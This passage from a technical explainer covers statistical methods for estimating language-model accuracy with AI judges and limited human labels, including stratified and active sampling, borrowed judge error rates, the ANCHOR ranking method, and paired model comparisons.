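Groups can also come from the prompts. Suppose a test has 500 arithmetic questions and 500 history questions. In arithmetic, the model gets 400 right, and the judge misjudges 5 right answers and 5 wrong ones. In history, the model gets 450 right, but the judge marks 30% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong answers as wrong, so its verdicts carry no information about which answers are right. Overall, the judge's verdicts match the true labels 82% of the time and the model's accuracy is 85%, which meets the theorem's condition.

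τ rises from 1.28 to 2.33 if the evaluator samples and corrects each subject separately instead of pooling them, because the useless history verdicts no longer dilute the useful arithmetic ones. The theorem still applies within history, but not within arithmetic, where the judge makes a tenth as many errors as the model.

Dorner and colleagues suggest that stratified PPI could save somewhat more in this way. But in their experiments with leading models, it rarely improved on ordinary stratified sampling by more than a factor of two. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculated the benefit of reviewing more answers in the groups where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. Even with squared correlations of 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, this required at most 12.9% fewer human reviews than reviewing the same share of each group.

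### Deciding answer by answer

Adaptive labelling goes further by giving each answer its own probability of being labelled. In *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès set this probability higher where a predictor is less certain. Their estimate starts from the predictions and adds the error found on each labelled answer, divided by that answer's probability of being labelled. An error on an answer with a one-in-four chance therefore counts four times, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The best probability is proportional to the typical size of the predictor's error on answers of that kind. In the running example, this rule gives τ = 1.63 with unlimited verdicts, the same as Neyman allocation.

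In practice the evaluator has to estimate those errors, and the benefit can disappear. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran one of the original experiments, which used a post-election survey. Labelling at a constant rate gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than the recommended mixture of constant and uncertainty-based rates.

They then analysed rules that can learn from past items but ignore the current one, and found that the best is a constant rate equal to the budget. The variance depends on one divided by the labelling probability, so labelling at the highest rate allowed always helps. Varying the rate around the same average would not help unless the predictor's reliability changed over time. For example, alternating between 5% and 15% multiplies the squared errors by 13.3 on average, compared with 10 for a steady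 10%.

In experiments on politeness ratings, wine reviews, the survey and synthetic data, labelling at a constant rate did about as well as deciding item by item whether to label. Both methods beat a baseline that used a constant rate but never updated its predictor. The gain therefore seems to have come from retraining the predictor on new labels rather than from choosing items carefully.

The proof of this result covers only rules that ignore the current item. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, summarises the result more broadly, as showing that uncertainty-driven sampling is no better in the long run than a fixed budget. The allocations in the table above depend on the current answer's verdict, and some of them save many labels. The evidence against a benefit from rules that use the current item is experimental, and none of the experiments measured a language model's accuracy.

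*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) offers some protection against poor uncertainty estimates. Its method combines an uncertainty-based rule with uniform sampling and is designed never to have a higher variance than either. Liu and colleagues' adaptation of this method beat uniform sampling for 18 of their 19 question-answering systems but beat proportional stratified sampling for only four.

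### Knowing the judge's error rates

The limit exists because the pass share can't determine b, p and q all at once. If the evaluator already knows p and q, every extra verdict makes the estimate of b more precise. Shen and colleagues give the variance for this case, which corresponds to

τ = 1 + ρ² × N/n

When the judge's error rates are known, τ grows without limit as the number of verdicts per label increases. For the judge in the running example, ten verdicts per label give τ = 3.4, and a hundred give τ = 25. If the error rates were unknown, τ could not exceed 1.32 for this judge.

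But now the evaluator has to trust the rates. If they are wrong, more verdicts only make the estimate converge on the wrong value. In the running example, an evaluator with unlimited verdicts who assumes p = 0.95 instead of 0.9 would estimate the model's accuracy at 83% instead of 90%. A small error in p shifts the estimate by about 1.5 times the error, while a small error in q shifts it by only about a sixth of the error. For an accurate model, it is therefore more important to know the rate of false fails accurately than the rate of false passes.

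Even rates that were once correct can go out of date, because a provider may change the model behind a judge without announcing it. Li's remedy is to have the judge re-mark a fixed set of human-labeled items at regular intervals. Because the items stay the same, any shift in the marks must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, this check detected the change in all 60 runs.

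Bounds on the error rates require less trust than exact values. Constrained maximum likelihood, a method that Shen and colleagues proposed in April 2026, uses a 75% range for each rate, calculated from the same labels as the estimate. These ranges contain no outside information, so the method cannot use them to exceed the limit on savings as it could with known rates. Reliable bounds from another source could save more labels.

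### Borrowing the error rates from older models

An evaluator who has tested many models with the same judge could assume that the judge will treat the next model the same way. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a method based on this idea, called ANCHOR, which places a new model in a human ranking without any human votes on that model.

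ANCHOR gives each model a score, and the probability that people prefer one model's reply to another's depends on the difference between the two scores. A judge's preference depends on the same difference multiplied by the judge's sensitivity, plus a bias that depends on features of the replies, such as length and formatting. The method learns the sensitivities and biases from human and AI comparisons of older models. The new model's score is then the only unknown, and AI comparisons are enough to estimate it.

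More AI comparisons make the new model's score more precise only up to a limit set by the number of past human votes. If all human scores were twice as large and all sensitivities half as large, the judges would behave in exactly the same way, so measuring the gaps between models in human terms requires human votes. The exception is a comparison between two equally good models, where precision keeps improving as AI comparisons accumulate because a gap of zero stays zero on any scale.

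In simulations where its assumptions held, ANCHOR had a typical error of 0.095 on the score scale, compared with 0.177 for an estimate from 150 human votes on the new model. The vote-based estimate's mean squared error was about 3.5 times as large as ANCHOR's. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also tested ANCHOR on 20 models from Chatbot Arena by treating each in turn as new. Its rankings differed from the human ranking by an average of 0.55 places per model, compared with 0.85 for the next best method. But its 95% confidence intervals contained the human score for only 14 of the 20 models. The human scores are themselves estimates, which explains some of the misses, but the intervals may also be too narrow.

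The method fails if a judge responds to something about the new model that the measured features don't capture. More AI comparisons won't reveal the problem, because a judge's comparisons cannot separate quality from a preference for some fixed feature of the answers, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*. If a judge favours long answers, the data look the same whether those answers are better or the judge is biased towards length. Any correction based only on the judge's comparisons therefore has to assume something, usually that length and quality are unrelated. In their tests, correcting on that assumption improved results on a benchmark of deliberately misleading answers and worsened them on two others.

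Xu, Zeng and colleagues propose two remedies. The evaluator can use a small set of trusted labels, ten or more, to check whether the correction helps for a particular judge and task. Or the evaluator can show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, so that any difference in its preferences must come from length.

### Accepting some bias

An estimate with a small bias can still be the better one if its variance is much lower. Suppose an evaluator of the model in the running example takes the judge's error rates from an older model and gets q right but assumes p = 0.91 instead of 0.90. With unlimited verdicts, the estimate is 88.5% instead of 90%. It has no random error, and its bias stays at 1.5 points however many labels the evaluator buys. The error of tuned PPI, by contrast, shrinks as the number of labels grows:

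| Labels | Typical error, borrowed error rates (points) | Typical error, tuned PPI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 314 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 3,000 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The typical error here is the square root of the mean squared error, and the figures for tuned PPI assume the best weight. The biased estimate is more accurate than tuned PPI only with fewer than 314 labels. In general, the two methods are equally accurate when the variance of the unbiased estimate equals the squared bias of the biased one. If the evaluator had assumed p = 0.95, the bias would be 6.9 points, and tuned PPI would be better with about 14 labels or more.

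The evaluator doesn't know the bias and so can't tell where the crossover is. With 314 labels, the standard error of a measured true positive rate is about 1.8 points, too large to detect a one-point error in the borrowed rate. By the time the evaluator has enough labels to detect such an error, tuned PPI is already more accurate.

### Estimating the difference between two models

Evaluators often care more about whether one model beats another than about either model's accuracy. If they label a separate random sample for each model, the variance of the estimated difference in accuracy is the sum of the two estimates' variances. A judge that meets the theorem's condition for both models can at most halve each variance, so it can at most halve the sum.

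That reasoning no longer works when both models answer the same questions. Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 questions with two options each. A gets 900 right and B gets 880 right:

| | Questions | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 920 | 0 |
| Only A right | 50 | +1 |
| Only B right | 30 | −1 |

Each question now contributes +1, 0 or −1 to the average instead of a yes-or-no score. Using the same questions for both models already cuts the variance to 0.0796/n, from 0.1956/n with separate samples of n questions per model.

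The evaluator can save far more labels without a judge. When the two models give the same answer, the difference in their scores is zero whatever the correct answer is, so those questions need no labels. Using all the labels on the 80 disputed questions reduces the variance to 0.006/n, a thirteenfold saving. This works only if the evaluator can tell whether two answers are equivalent, which is easy on a multiple-choice exam but hard for essays.

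A judge can then help only with the disputed questions, so its overall accuracy matters little. Suppose the judge is right on 85% of all questions, less often than either model, but on 90% of the disputed ones, whichever model is right. It would cut the remaining variance by a factor of 2.7, even though the theorem limits the saving to less than a factor of two when estimating either model's own accuracy. Another judge could be right on 96% of all questions and still save no labels if it is right on only half of the disputed ones. Disputed questions are probably harder than average, which would make judges less useful for comparing models than their overall accuracy suggests.

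Borrowed error rates are especially risky here. An evaluator might label only model A's answers and use them to correct the judge's verdicts on model B as well. Fiedler showed that any correction with shared error rates has to divide by p + q − 1, as the Rogan–Gladen correction does, which magnifies the bias if the rates differ. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as judge. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the estimates varied wildly:

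| Method | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the judge's error rates across models took half as many labels as measuring them for each model, but it confidently ranked the worse model higher. Tuned PPI identified the better model but overstated its lead, and its interval also missed the true value. On mathematics questions, the judge's measured error rates did not clearly differ between the two models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied.

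An evaluator can more safely share labels between models by hiding from the human raters which model wrote each answer. Their labels then depend only on the prompt and the text, so labels for one model's answers also carry information about similar answers from the other. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, used this principle to compare how Democrats and Republicans spoke about immigrants in Congress. The standard errors were about a third smaller than with ordinary bias correction, which would need about 2.25 times as many labels to match them. The method has to learn a compact summary of each text that keeps everything the raters respond to, and nobody appears to have tested it on comparisons between language models.
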